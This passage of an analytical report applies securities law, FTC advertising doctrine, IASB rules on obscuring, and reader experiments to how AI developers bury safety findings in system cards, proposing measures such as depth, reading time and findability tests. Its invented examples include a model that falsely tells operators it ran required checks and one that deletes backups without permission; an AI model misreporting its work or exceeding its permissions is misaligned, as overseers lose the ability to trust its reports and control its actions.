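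A stronger objection from companies is that "the public" makes thousands of different decisions and nobody can write for all of them. But a developer knows what it sells the model for and which dangers it tested for. In the plant example, it could reasonably predict which decisions the manager and the regulator would face, even if it had never heard of the town. If it worried about misuse, it could describe the fault without explaining how to trigger it.

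The public standard is a way of judging documents, and securities law gives the residents no right to sue under it. But it means that a company can properly treat the same finding differently in two documents. Leaving the plant fault out of the prospectus may be defensible, while putting it in a footnote to the system card is not. A developer therefore can't excuse a poorly signposted system card by saying that its securities lawyers considered the fact immaterial.

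### How expert the reader has to be

After identifying the decision, a critic has to judge how much skill to expect from the person making it. American courts expect a good deal of effort from the reasonable investor, as their "cover-to-cover" assumption suggests, but less expertise. The U.S. Supreme Court explained the difference in *Virginia Bankshares v. Sandberg* (1991).

In 1986 a bank holding company set out to buy the 15% of a Virginia bank that it did not already own, at $42 a share. The directors told the roughly 2,000 minority shareholders that this was a "high" value. The proxy statement added that the price exceeded both the bank's book value and recent market prices. A shareholder named Sandberg refused to sign over her vote and sued. Evidence at trial showed that the premium over book value disappeared once the bank's property holdings were valued at current prices. The buyer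 also dominated the thin market in the shares, so the market price was a poor guide to their value. There was evidence that the bank was worth more than $60 a share as a going concern. The jury awarded her $18 a share, the difference between $42 and $60.

The directors argued that shareholders who received accurate facts could see through a misleading recommendation. Justice Souter accepted that true statements can sometimes discredit a misleading one so plainly that nobody is at risk of being deceived. But he wrote that the statement remains misleading "if it would take a financial analyst to spot the tension", and that a proxy statement should inform its readers and not "challenge the reader's critical wits". Sandberg lost anyway, because the merger did not legally need the minority's votes.

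With a system card, the equivalent of the financial analyst is a specialist in testing AI models. In the file-deletion example, a specialist would see at once that the footnote on page 170 undercuts the reassuring sentence on page 9. The hospital manager deciding whether to leave the model running overnight probably would not, even after reading both passages. By Souter's reasoning, the sentence on page 9 is still misleading despite the footnote if the manager is one of the card's intended readers.

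Developers might reply that they write system cards for specialists. The FTC, the American agency that polices deceptive business practices, has a sensible test for this. The agency judges a statement from the position of a reasonable consumer, or of a reasonable member of a particular group if the company aimed the statement at that group. By this test, a developer's conduct helps determine who the reader is. Anthropic sends prospective buyers to its system card, so a reasonable buyer is one of the card's readers, even if researchers are too.

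The word "reasonable" also protects the company, because the FTC does not hold companies liable for every interpretation a consumer puts on their words. A buyer who skipped a plain warning in the summary would have little to complain about. When a card has several audiences, the fairest approach is to judge the disclosure of each material fact from the standpoint of the least expert group that needs it to make a decision. The plant manager needs to know that the model fails more often than the developer first thought, but only the specialists need the confidence interval.

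### Whether it helps that experts already knew

Companies accused of misleading investors can also argue that informed traders already knew the truth. This argument depends on a part of *Basic* that made fraud suits much easier to bring. Individual shareholders rarely read corporate statements, so the Court allowed judges to presume that anyone who buys at the market price relies on the integrity of that price. It quoted a lower court's description of the market as the investor's "unpaid agent", which gathers the available information and reports it as a price.

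The same reasoning can defeat a claim. The Court said that if the "market makers", the dealers who stand ready to buy and sell a share, had known about the merger talks, Basic's denials would not have distorted the price. Lawyers call this the truth-on-the-market defence. Suppose a company buries a serious fault on page 170 of its prospectus, and twenty analysts find it on the first morning and sell. The price falls, so an investor who then buys without opening the document pays the lower price and is not harmed because the fault was buried.

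Courts have limited the defence even for investors. The Second Circuit has required the correction to reach the public with enough "intensity and credibility" to counterbalance the misleading statement. In June 2004 the SEC relied on that decision in an amicus brief, a submission from a non-party to the case. Investors in a Merrill Lynch technology fund had complained that the fund did not disclose that Merrill Lynch was also doing investment banking for about a third of the companies in the fund. The trial judge dismissed the claims partly because anyone could have worked this out from public filings. The investors' lawyers said that doing so had taken 245 hours of professional work and $7,000 in computer services.

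The SEC distinguished information that somebody could find from information that is reasonably available to shareholders. Companies were then filing more than 100,000 documents a year on EDGAR, the SEC's public database. The SEC argued in a brief that expecting investors to know everything there was like expecting them to know everything in the Library of Congress. The Seventh Circuit had called it "pointless and costly" to make firms reprint public information, but the SEC read that remark as covering only facts so widely known that investors would have them anyway. The SEC's reading seems right, since otherwise a company could leave almost anything out of a prospectus as long as it appeared in some other filing.

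Nothing like a share price protects the people who live near the chemical plant. If twenty specialists read the footnote about the fault, the town does not automatically become safer. Residents could not use the developer's share price as a warning either, because an expected loss of 0.0004% would be too small to distinguish from ordinary daily movements.

Other intermediaries can sometimes do part of the job. An insurer that read the card might raise the plant's premiums, which would at least alert the manager. Regulators could order the operator to disconnect the model, and a journalist could report the danger. But a news story reaches only some residents, who must then decide what to do, whereas a price reaches every buyer at purchase and adjusts to the size of the problem without any effort from the buyer. The informed readers may also be the wrong people if the footnote describes a weakness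 that attackers can exploit, and residents are then worse off when experts find it before the plant manager does.

The defence can still carry over in a narrow form. If the plant manager understood the finding and took the model off the controls, the residents were protected even though none of them had read the card. The developer has to show that someone with the power to prevent the harm knew in time and acted. Showing that the finding was on the internet or that AI researchers were discussing it isn't enough.

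### Whether language models put an end to burying

The 245 hours of work in the Merrill Lynch case would probably take far less time today, because a language model can read hundreds of pages in seconds and answer questions about them. Some people therefore argue that burying a fact no longer works, since anyone can ask what is on page 170.

An early version of this argument came from accounting research. In *Bloated Disclosures*, Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2023) used ChatGPT to summarise transcripts of investor calls and the section of annual reports where managers discuss results. They found that the summaries explained the market's reaction better than the full documents did. Chicago Booth, the business school where they worked, put the bloat at about 70%, measured by how much longer the documents were than the summary length ChatGPT judged best. This measure would count a warning as bloat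 if ChatGPT considered it redundant, which is a weakness for anyone worried about buried hazards. Nikolaev has since withdrawn a newer version of the paper, so the figure is now mainly of historical interest.

Later work separates reading a passage from finding it. Du and Tang (2025), in *Cognitive Load and Information Processing in Financial Markets*, asked six AI systems 432 numerical questions about company filings, each under twelve conditions, for 31,104 answers in all. The systems answered 47.2% correctly when they worked from passages selected by an ordinary keyword search, and 99.5% when they were given exactly the right passage. Their main difficulty was locating the passages and reconstructing the tables around them. Du and Tang also found that in 2024 longer filings tended to be easier for machines to process, because large companies attach more of the standard data tags that software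 can read. System cards have no comparable tags, so page count may be a better guide to how hard they are for machines to process than it is for company filings.

*Reading Is Not Using* (2026) distinguishes a model's ability to quote a fact from its use of that fact. A current model can take in a whole annual report at once and quote a particular item almost without error when asked directly, so developers can argue that search matters less now. But the model may still ignore that item when it forms an overall judgement of the company, and standard tests of reading comprehension don't detect this. A hospital manager who asks whether a model is safe to run overnight wants a judgement, and would get little benefit from a footnote that the assistant could have quoted but didn't take into account.

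Readers also have to know what to ask. In Du and Tang's experiment the researchers wrote the questions, so the systems always knew which fact to look for. If the manager already suspects that the model deletes backups without permission and asks about it, an assistant will probably find the 12 failures. Noticing unprompted that something important is missing or out of place is a different skill, and researchers have begun to test it separately. *FilingLoop* (2026) is a benchmark built from the SEC's past reviews of companies going public. It tests whether an AI agent can find consequential omissions in a filing on its own, ask the company for the missing facts and check that the final documents contain them. This is much closer to what a reader of a prospectus needs than answering a question about a number.

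A summary has to leave out some facts, and which ones depends on the reader. Even a 70% cut would leave Anthropic's 317-page card of June 2026 at about 95 pages, which few buyers would read, and most people would ask for a single page. An assistant summarising the chemical-plant developer's documents could rightly omit the fault for an investor but should include it for the plant manager. If the assistant isn't told who is asking, it has to guess.

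Companies can also adjust to machine readers. *Reading Is Not Using* cites two accounting studies. One found that companies supplied more detailed disclosure after a mandate made filings easier to process, which suggests that documents may get longer as reading gets easier. The other found that as machines read more filings, companies changed their writing to suit machine readers. Neither study shows that anyone wrote to hide something from a machine. But AI developers understand better than most companies how models summarise text, and a buyer may well use a developer's own model to summarise that developer's system card. A developer that wants to rely on machine readers as a defence should be able to show that other companies' models mention the hazard when asked the sort of question an ordinary buyer would ask, without further prompting.

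## Measuring how hard a fact is to find

Once a critic has established that a fact matters to a particular reader, the next step is to determine how much work that reader would need to do to find and understand it. Complaints that a company buried something often rest on an impression, which the company can counter with its own. Accountants and advertising regulators have developed more precise criteria, some of which a critic can turn into numbers.

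### The accounting definition of obscuring

The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) writes the accounting rules that listed companies follow in the European Union and many other countries. Its definition of material information used to mention only omissions and misstatements, but *Definition of Material* (October 2018) added obscuring. Under the new definition, a fact is material if omitting, misstating or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to affect the decisions of investors, lenders and other creditors who rely on a company's financial statements. A company obscures information, whatever its motive, if the way it communicates the information affects those readers much as omitting or misstating it would.

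The Board was responding partly to companies that published too much. Some had told it that they treated the disclosure rules as a checklist because auditors and regulators were less likely to challenge a company that included everything. Under the old wording, information was material if it "could influence" decisions, and critics pointed out that almost anything could influence somebody. Some wanted the Board to use "would", as the U.S. Supreme Court had in *TSC*, but the Board declined because it feared that companies would then treat information as immaterial until someone proved otherwise.

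The Board gave five examples of obscuring, which are easier to follow with an invented case. Suppose a developer sells a model that installs software updates for hospitals and banks. After each update, the model should test that the system still works and report to the person in charge. In 7 of 50 long test runs it reported that it had done the test when it hadn't. The previous model did this in 1 of 50 runs. An IT manager who relies on these reports would want to know that, but the developer could obscure it in any of these ways:

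| IASB example | What the developer could do | What a critic can check |
|---|---|---|
| Vague or unclear language | Write that the model's reports were "not consistently concordant with execution logs" | Whether an IT manager can restate the fact after reading it |
| Scattering | Give the failures on page 171, the number of runs on page 40 and the previous model's result on page 212 | How many passages a reader has to combine |
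| Grouping unlike items | Add 950 short runs that had no failures, and report a failure rate of 0.7% instead of 14% | Whether an average mixes easy cases with the ones that matter |
| Splitting like items | Describe the 7 failures in seven sections, each as a single incident | Whether the total gives a different picture from the parts |
| Hiding among immaterial items | Put the result among 300 footnotes, most of them about hardware settings | Whether a reader can tell which footnotes are important |

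Grouping results that differ and splitting results that are alike are opposite mistakes, so a developer can't avoid both by always giving more detail or always giving less. The IASB's *IFRS 18 Presentation and Disclosure in Financial Statements* requires companies to group items that share characteristics and separate those that don't. By that rule, the developer should report the long and short runs separately because the model behaved differently in them, and report the 7 failures together because they are the same failure.

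The Board admitted that obscuring is "inherently more judgemental" than omitting or misstating, and considered dropping it. It stressed that it was not banning immaterial information or telling companies how to organise their accounts. It also confirmed that if omitting a fact would not have influenced anyone's decision, obscuring it could not have either.

The definition used to be in IAS 1, the standard on presenting financial statements. The IASB moved it to the replacement standard, IFRS 18, issued in April 2024, where it is in paragraph B1 of the IASB's *Appendix B Application guidance*. Companies must apply IFRS 18 to financial years that begin on or after 1 January 2027, according to XBRL International's *EU officially adopts IFRS 18* (2026), though they may adopt it earlier. Most accounts for 2026 will therefore still follow IAS 1. Neither standard covers system cards, but the Board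 proposed the same test of omitting, misstating or obscuring in a draft on management commentary, the narrative report in which managers explain a company's results, which is closer to a system card than a balance sheet is.

### Net impression and fine print

The FTC starts from the claim a company makes to its customers and asks whether any qualification reaches them. In its 1983 policy statement on deception, it said it judges an advertisement by its net impression, or what the whole advertisement leads a reasonable consumer to believe. It quoted a court's remark that it should look at "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". Accurate text further down may not correct a false headline, because reasonable consumers may glance only at the headline.

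Whether small print is enough can depend on the importance of the fact it discloses. Litton Industries advertised its products with a survey of independent service technicians and qualified the claim in two notes, both in the same small type. One note disclosed that the survey covered only agencies Litton had authorised. The FTC held that this did not correct the headline's misleading description of who had taken part. The FTC accepted the other note, "Litton and one other brand", because it was a qualification "of only limited relevance".

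It also matters whether readers have to see the disclosure before they decide. In a case about a contest advertisement, the FTC found that the body had corrected a possibly misleading headline, because nobody could enter without reading the body. In a case against Giant Food, a supermarket chain, it agreed that few if any readers would have bothered with the fine print. Most system cards are like the Giant Food advertisement, since a customer can usually start using a model without opening its card.

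The FTC's staff later gave more detailed advice in *.com Disclosures* (2013). A disclosure can qualify a claim but cannot correct a false one, so if the disclosure contradicts the claim, the advertiser has to change the claim. The staff also warned that neither font size nor location is decisive, because "the ultimate test" is whether consumers actually receive the information. The law firm Mintz (2014) describes four headings used by the agency that are easier for companies to apply: prominence (whether a disclosure is big enough to read), presentation (whether its wording is easy to understand), placement (whether it is where people are likely to look) and proximity (whether it is close to the claim it modifies).

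The IASB assumes a reader who knows business and studies the accounts diligently, with an adviser's help if necessary, while the FTC recognises that reasonable consumers often don't read an entire advertisement. A diligent reader will probably get to page 171, so the main obstacles are vague wording and scattered information. For an ordinary buyer, whether the fact has any effect may depend on its page number. A critic who has identified the least expert group that needs the fact will know which of these problems to concentrate on.

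### The measures applied to one report

Suppose the developer of the update model publishes a system card of 240 pages, with 400 words on each. It discloses the false reports only in a footnote at the bottom of page 171:

"In 7 of 50 long agentic runs, the model's reports of which verification steps it had completed did not match the execution logs. This happened in 1 run for the predecessor model under comparable conditions, though differences in scaffolding may limit the comparison. Analysis is ongoing, and these observations did not change the overall risk determination in the second chapter."

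In "agentic" runs, the model carries out a series of actions by itself, and "scaffolding" is the software around the model. The launch post calls the model "our safest model yet" and links to the first page of the card.

Depth is the position of the fact as a percentage of the report's length. Page 171 of 240 is 71% of the way through.

The share of words is 60 out of 96,000, or 0.06%.

Reading time is how long a reader starting on page 1 would take to reach the footnote. About 68,300 words come before it. At an assumed 240 words a minute, reaching the footnote takes 285 minutes, or 4¾ hours, and reading it takes 15 seconds.

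The last measure is whether the fact conflicts with the headline claim. "Safest" compares the new model with earlier ones, but it made false reports in 14% of long runs, up from 2% for the previous model. The developer might defend the claim by saying that the new model is safer on average across all its tests, or that 50 runs is a small sample. If the two models were equally prone to false reports, the new one would still do at least this much worse by chance about 3% of the time.

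The developer could also defend "safest model yet" as puffery, a boast that nobody takes literally. The FTC generally ignores puffery, but in 1978 it rejected that defence from a company that had called its television antenna an "electronic miracle". The developer's case is probably weaker, since a reader would assume that it had compared its models before making the claim. If its evidence is the average, it could instead write that the model refuses harmful requests more reliably than earlier ones but misreports its own work more often.

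Now suppose the developer leaves the footnote as it is and adds a 30-word sentence to the summary, halfway down page 3: "In 7 of 50 long test runs, the model falsely told its operator that it had carried out a required check, compared with 1 of 50 for the previous model."

| Measure | Footnote only | Footnote and summary sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of first mention | 71% | 1% |
| Share of the report's words | 0.06% | 0.09% |
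| Reading time before first mention | 4 hours 45 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Conflict with "our safest model yet" | Yes | Yes, until the developer changes the launch post |

The sentence cuts the reading time by a factor of almost 70 but barely changes the share of words. It takes up about 2% of a four-page summary, which better indicates how likely a reader is to notice it. It doesn't help customers who read only the launch post. In the FTC's view, a seller may break the law by making first contact with a buyer through a deceptive claim, even if the buyer learns the truth before paying.

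### Headings, links and searches

Few people would read 170 pages to reach a footnote. Most would use the table of contents, links or a text search, and the developer's choices affect how well each of these works. The estimates below assume a two-page table of contents, the same reading speed and 15 seconds to check each search result.

| Route to the footnote | Words to read | Time |
|---|---|---|
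| Start on page 1, or follow the link in the launch post | 68,300 | 4 hours 45 minutes |
| Contents, then a section called "Additional agentic results" that starts on page 165 | 3,600 | 15 minutes |
| Contents, then a heading on page 171, "False reports of completed checks" | 1,200 | 5 minutes |
| A link in the launch post straight to page 171 | 400 | Under 2 minutes |
| Search for "verification", with the footnote as the 64th match | Varies | 16 minutes |
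| Search for "false", "lied" or "fake" | None | The footnote does not come up |

The 15 minutes for the vague heading is probably too low, since the reader may not pick the right section first. An IT manager worried about false reports has little reason to look under "Additional agentic results". With the specific heading, a reader learns from the table of contents alone that false reports happened.

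Whether a search finds a fact depends on whether the reader and the developer use the same words. The developer wrote "divergence" and "concordant", but an ordinary reader would probably search for "false" or "lied". A critic can test this by listing five or six words that the intended reader would try, then counting how many lead to the fact and how many irrelevant matches come first. Plain wording makes a fact easier to find as well as easier to understand.

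A direct link is the quickest way to reach a fact, if readers click on it. In 2013 the FTC's staff advised advertisers to make links obvious, place them close to the claim, take consumers straight to the disclosure, and use labels that convey the importance and nature of what the link leads to. A launch post could follow the advice on labels with "Where this model did worse than the last one" but not with "Read the system card." The staff also told advertisers to monitor how many people click and make changes accordingly. A developer with its own website could easily do this for a launch post, and the results would be better evidence than any estimate of reading time.

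Readers who don't follow a link miss the disclosure behind it, however good the link is. When the FTC released the guidance, it advised against relying on links to disclose product costs or certain health and safety issues. In 2022 it asked for comments on updating the guidance, including on links and on disclosures that consumers must go through several web pages to reach, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2022). A safety finding that contradicts a launch post should therefore probably appear in the post itself, with a link to the method.

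### Where the measures mislead

Detail normally comes late in a document. Under IASB standards, the main financial statements summarise, the notes give more detailed information, and companies must cross-reference each item in the main statements to any related note. Similarly, the developer can put the records of all 50 runs on page 230, at a depth of 96%, without burying anything, provided that the summary gives the result and the location of the records. A critic should measure the depth at which a fact is first plainly stated, not the depth of its supporting material.

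A developer can also improve its depth score without making a fact easier to find. If it added a 100-page appendix to the invented card, the footnote would be on page 171 of 340 and its depth would fall from 71% to 50%. Readers would still need 4¾ hours to reach it from page 1, and they would have more footnotes and search results to sort through. Similarly, moving chapters into a separate document shortens the card but gives readers another document to find.

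The share of words is the weakest of the measures. A 60-word passage makes up 0.06% of the report whether it describes a serious failure or a formatting change, and a simple fact doesn't need many words. Comparing the passage's length with the space given to good news on the same subject is more informative. If the developer used 2,400 words to describe how honestly the model answers questions and 60 words to describe its false reports, the ratio would be 40 to 1. The developer might still have a good reason for the difference, such as a complicated method that needed explaining.

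At 150 words a minute, which may be more realistic for technical text, the 4¾ hours becomes more than 7½. Few people read from the first page, so the estimate is best treated as the time needed by a reader who gets no help from headings, links or searches. Tests with actual readers are a better measure because they also show how many people give up.

All the measures of position can miss a vague sentence in a prominent place. Suppose the developer wrote in its summary, "Results on verification during extended tasks were mixed, and we continue to improve in this area." That sentence would have the same depth and reading time as the plain version, but an IT manager who read it would not learn that the model makes false reports. The FTC found a similar problem in advertisements for Listerine mouthwash, which included routine statements that Listerine could not prevent colds absolutely, followed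 by promises of fewer colds. The agency held that those statements did not correct the false message that Listerine prevents colds, although anyone who saw the advertisements could have found them.

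## Evidence on whether readers miss buried facts

Only tests on people can settle whether readers miss buried facts. A critic can calculate that someone reading a report from the start would take 4¾ hours to reach a footnote on page 171, but the developer can reply that real readers skip, search and ask colleagues. Researchers have tested this with website terms, drug advertisements, laboratory games and company accounts. Nobody appears to have published such a test on AI system cards by early October 2026, so critics have to extrapolate from other kinds of document.

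### Clauses that almost nobody noticed

In the best-known experiment, reported in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) invited 543 students to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network whose policies they had adapted from LinkedIn's. They added two clauses to the terms of service. One let NameDrop share users' data with employers and the US National Security Agency, and the other required users to hand over their first-born child as payment.

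The students could join without opening the privacy policy, and 74% did so. They could not skip the page with the terms, which would take an average adult 15 to 17 minutes to read. They spent an average of 51 seconds on it, and half left within about 14 seconds. Of the students, 93% accepted the terms and 98% missed the clauses.

Older people tell pollsters that they worry about privacy and read privacy policies, so Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch repeated their experiment in June 2017 with 500 Americans aged 50 or over. *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"* (2022) reports the results. This time the terms required users to give up a kidney, instead of their first-born child, within six months and at their own expense. The terms were 4,741 words long, and half the participants spent 32 seconds or less on them, enough time to read about 130 words. Of the 500, 417 accepted the terms and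 four mentioned the kidney.

The study's weak point is how it measured noticing. Participants were asked to describe any concerns about the policies, and anyone who didn't mention the clause was counted as having probably missed it. But some people may have seen the clause and taken it for a joke, or assumed that a university study would not collect their organs. Knowing that they were taking part in academic research may also have made participants more willing to click "agree". Still, the timings suggest that miscounting could not have changed the result much. Only 37 of the 500 participants spent five minutes or more on the terms. If all 37 had noticed the clause and nobody else had, 93% would still have missed it.

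Neither experiment shows that the clauses were hard to find. The kidney clause was in plain English in a section headed "Payment", and no group saw a version with the clause at the top. People missed it because they barely read the document. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, a submission to Canada's privacy commissioner, Obar (2016) argued that the problem was not only the length, number or complexity of policies, but also that users saw them as an obstacle to something they wanted to do. The students who felt most overloaded with information were less likely to read the terms, so the volume of text probably does matter. But a shorter document would not have helped someone who left after 14 seconds.

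A customer who clicks through a launch post to start using a model is in much the same position as a NameDrop user. A regulator or hospital IT manager assessing the model has a reason to read its system card and should miss less. The 98% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many careful readers would miss a footnote, but a better guide to what happens when a company relies on a link or tick-box to inform people who came for something else.

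Earlier studies that Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch review found similar behavior. In a study of more than 48,000 visitors to software sellers' websites in 2007, fewer than 0.2% opened the terms, and those who did stayed for about 30 seconds. In a 2013 experiment, nearly 80% of 64 people who had only a link to a privacy policy ticked the box without opening it. Other participants saw the full 451-word policy on the screen and looked at it for close to a minute, which is enough time for an average reader to read about half. A short text shown on the screen seems to get far more attention than a long one behind a link, although looking at a text for a minute doesn't prove that anyone understood it.

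Timing readers is more reliable than asking them whether they read a document. In a companion survey, the older participants said they had spent more than 16 minutes on Facebook's privacy policy when they signed up, but those who opened NameDrop's 7,727-word policy spent an average of 70 seconds on it.

### Readers who know that complexity means bad news

People who read a complicated report may still misjudge it, though economists have a reason to expect otherwise. If readers treat complexity as a bad sign, a company with good news will report it in simple terms to set itself apart. Companies with fairly good news will then do the same to avoid being grouped with the rest, and so on, until only the company with the worst news has any reason to write a complicated report. Readers could then infer the worst from complexity alone, an outcome economists call unravelling. In earlier laboratory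 games where players could choose to say nothing, repeated feedback pushed them towards this outcome.

In *Complex Disclosure*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2018) tested whether the same thing happens when players must tell the truth but can make it complicated. At a Harvard Business School laboratory, 294 people aged 25 or under played 30 rounds in changing pairs. In each round the computer drew a secret number from 1 to 10 and showed it to one player, the sender. The sender had to report it truthfully to the other player, the receiver, but could present it as a single number or as up to 20 numbers that added up to it. A 2 could appear as "2", or as 7, −9 and 4. The receiver then had 60 seconds to guess the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses and senders earned more for high ones, so a sender with a low number had a reason to obscure it. After each round both players learned the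 true number.

Senders hid bad news by making it complex. When the secret number was 1 or 2, more than 72% of them presented it as 15 or more numbers, and when it was 9 or 10, more than 72% used five or fewer. This worked, because receivers' guesses for the most complex reports averaged 4.2, while the secret numbers averaged 3.7.

Receivers guessed too high when they had a complex report in front of them, even though they knew that complexity was bad news. Trust in the senders does not explain this error. After the last round, all the players answered questions about how senders had behaved, and their answers implied that the secret number behind a report of 15 or more numbers averaged about 2.5, which was lower than the true average.

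Jin and colleagues at first attributed this to overconfidence. They gave 160 of the players a test with four sums of 20 numbers each, like the most complex reports. About 34% got all four right, but 42% thought they had. Complexity itself suggests a small number, so receivers with unreliable arithmetic should lower their guesses, but those who trust their arithmetic won't lower them enough. The published paper was less certain. *Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2022) concluded that the mistakes could come either from overconfidence or from naivety about why senders make reports complex.

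On either explanation, the receivers were suspicious of complex reports and their suspicion did not protect them. This undercuts the argument that a long, tangled model card is harmless because sensible readers will be suspicious of it. Over the 30 rounds, receivers reduced their overestimates on complex reports by about half, but they learned the true answer within moments of each guess. The buyer of an AI model may not learn it for months, if ever.

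The game was artificial, though, and the average error was modest, at half a point on a ten-point scale. The players were young people doing sums for small amounts of money. They couldn't skip the report, so the experiment measured how people misjudge a fact they have been shown, not whether they find it. The senders also had only one number to report and a clear incentive to hide it, which is seldom true of people who write system cards.

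Experts may also choose not to read. Qu, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Inattention and Disclosure Complexity*, studied a game in which players do well by matching other players' choices, somewhat as a short-term trader does well by guessing what others will pay. Players could also analyse an extra disclosure. In laboratory experiments, those able to understand it were less likely to analyse it when they had to coordinate with others, especially if they believed the others wouldn't understand it. This weakens the expectation that specialists will read difficult documents on everybody's behalf. The finding applies best to markets, because a safety regulator doesn't need to match the choices of less informed people, and a reviewer gets credit for finding what others missed.

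### Serious risks among minor ones

Even when readers notice a serious fact, the material around it can change how serious it seems. American rules require drug advertisements to list the most severe side effects and the most frequent ones, so stroke and suicidal thoughts may appear beside dry mouth and headache. People may judge a list by its average, so adding a headache could make the drug seem safer, though it cannot make it safer. Suppose someone rates four serious side effects at 9 out of 10 for severity and two minor ones at 2. Including the minor ones raises the total from 36 to 40 but lowers the average from 9 to 6.7.

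Sivanathan and Kakkar (2017), in *The Unintended Consequences of Argument Dilution in Direct-to-Consumer Drug Advertisements*, ran six experiments with 3,059 Americans, whom they recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In each experiment some participants saw or heard the full list of side effects, while others got the same material without the minor ones. All of them then rated how severe the side effects were, on a scale from 1 to 7. The results of five of the experiments were:

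| Drug and format | Participants | Rating with the full list | Rating with serious side effects only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cymbalta, audio advertisement | 804 | 5.43 | 5.62 |
| Lunesta, print advertisement | 400 | 4.09 | 4.41 |
| Abilify, one-page summary of benefits and harms | 399 | 5.33 | 5.74 |
| Concerta, text of an advertisement | 452 | 5.13 | 5.47 |
| Xylopinol, an invented drug, short description | 400 | 5.52 | 5.85 |

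Listing minor side effects along with the serious ones made the drug seem less dangerous every time. For Cymbalta, the difference came from three seconds of audio that mentioned nausea, dry mouth and constipation. The effect was small, averaging 0.285 standard deviations across the experiments (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.37). In a randomly chosen pair with one person from each group, the person who saw only the serious side effects would give the higher danger rating about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the minor ones made no difference.

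People who heard the full Cymbalta advertisement remembered more of the serious side effects than people who heard only the serious ones, 3.2 on average against 2.8. In the group that heard only the serious side effects, people who remembered more of them also rated the drug as more dangerous, but in the group that heard the full list, remembering more made almost no difference to the rating. A critic who tests only whether readers noticed a serious finding could therefore miss this problem.

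Changing the layout solved the problem in the Xylopinol experiment. Another 204 people saw the full list with the serious side effects in large bold red type and the minor ones in ordinary black. Their average rating was 5.84, almost the same as that of people who saw only the serious ones. The developer of a system card could probably get some of this benefit without deleting anything, by setting apart the findings that should worry a reader. But the Xylopinol list had only six items in a single sentence, and nobody knows whether bold type would help as much with one finding among hundreds.

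The evidence is weaker on whether dilution changes what people do. In Sivanathan and Kakkar's experiments with Cymbalta, Lunesta and Xylopinol, people who saw the full list of side effects did not rate the drug as significantly more attractive overall, although the researchers concluded that longer lists make drugs more attractive. They found only an indirect link, in which people who thought the side effects were milder also liked the drug more. The participants also rated the drugs on a screen and did not have to decide whether to take them.

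Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have compared full statements of risk with shorter ones limited to risks that are serious and that patients can act on. According to Pink Sheet's *TV Drug Ads* (2017), viewers of television advertisements with fewer risks remembered more, but they also said they hadn't been given enough information. This seems to conflict with the Cymbalta result, where the longer version produced better recall, but the shorter Cymbalta version left out three side effects, while the FDA researchers shortened the whole statement. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulatory affairs, noted that earlier research on recall had also produced mixed results. The evidence is too mixed to claim that extra material always makes readers forget the important parts. The finding that extra trivial risks make the serious ones seem milder has more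 support.

The viewers' complaint shows that people can remember a short list better and still sense that it leaves something out, which gives developers an argument for keeping the detail somewhere. The FDA has also studied how to present risks without cutting them. In one experiment, consumers watched a 75-second advertisement for a fictional drug among several other commercials. They understood the risks better when the words appeared on the screen while a voice read them out.

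The FDA experiment closest to the problem of risks buried in footnotes was still being planned when Mulero (2018) described it in *FDA to Study Drug Risk Information in DTC Print Ads*. Print advertisements for drugs usually list the risks on the main page and again, in more detail, in a separate "brief summary". The agency wanted to test the effects of the amount and placement of this information. It cited research showing that repetition helps people remember, especially older adults, and inferred from a 2002 survey that people might be more likely to read risks on the main page. If so, a developer should repeat an important finding in the summary as well as the chapter, but repeating everything would bury the important findings again.

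### Investors who read for a living

*Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) suggests that professional investors also miss buried facts, though they have more skill and stronger incentives than people signing up for a website. The paper compares the annual and quarterly reports that American companies filed from 1995 to 2014 with the same companies' earlier reports. Most companies reuse much of last year's text, so a substantial change in wording is often a sign that something has happened. Share prices reacted little when the altered reports came out, but those companies' shares did worse over the following months. An investor who bet against the companies that had changed their wording, and bought those that hadn't, would have earned up to 1.88% a month more than standard models of share returns predict. Changes to the risk factors were especially informative.

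The higher returns don't look like a reward for taking more risk, because the companies that changed their wording were the ones more likely to go bankrupt. However, the 1.88% figure comes from the most profitable version of the strategy, before trading costs. The data also end in 2014, and software has since made it much easier to compare two reports. Even so, the study is useful for judging system cards, because the investors had every page and could have found the news by comparing one year's report with the last. A reader who opens only the newest card has no easy way to see that a reassuring sentence has disappeared.

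*Lazy Prices* does not show whether a fact's position within a report matters. Ahmed, Kilic and Lobo's *Does Recognition versus Disclosure Matter?* (2006), a study of American banks, comes closer. Before a change in the accounting rules, banks recorded some derivatives (contracts whose value depends on something else, such as interest rates) on the balance sheet and gave the value of others only in the notes. Share prices reflected the values on the balance sheet but not those in the notes. When the new rule moved the remaining derivatives to the balance sheet, prices began to reflect them too.

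The study's result may mean that investors overlook notes, or that they read the notes but trust them less. Companies and auditors sometimes take more care over figures on the balance sheet, and a sensible investor would allow for that. The study can't separate inattention from distrust, but an experiment can by giving people identical text in two places, so that only its position differs.

### A findability test

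A reviewer can test whether readers would miss a particular fact in a particular card by measuring its findability, the share of intended readers who locate it within a realistic time. For example, the reviewer could test the footnote on page 171 of the invented card for the software-update model, which disclosed that the model had falsely reported completing a check in 7 of 50 long runs.

The reviewer recruits 60 people who manage IT systems, since they are the least expert group that needs the fact. Each person gets 30 minutes with the complete card, including its table of contents and a working text search. They all answer one question, "Which findings in this document would most affect whether you let the model install updates on its own?" The reviewer counts an answer as a success if it mentions that the model reports doing checks it hasn't done.

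The wording of the question largely determines what the test measures. If the reviewer asked whether the model ever makes false reports, people would know what to search for, and the test would measure how well they can find it. An open question puts them closer to the position of a manager who doesn't yet know there is a problem. As with the NameDrop question, though, people may notice something and not mention it. The reviewer can reduce this problem by collecting the answers, then showing everyone a list of findings, some of them invented, and asking which ones they saw. The invented findings show how many people are guessing. Two people should score the open answers separately, without knowing which version of the card each reader had.

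Suppose 6 of the 60 managers find the fact. The rate is 10%, but another 60 managers would probably give a slightly different number. The 95% confidence interval, which allows for this chance variation, runs from about 5% to 20%. Even at 20%, the figure most favorable to the developer, about four in five managers would miss the fact.

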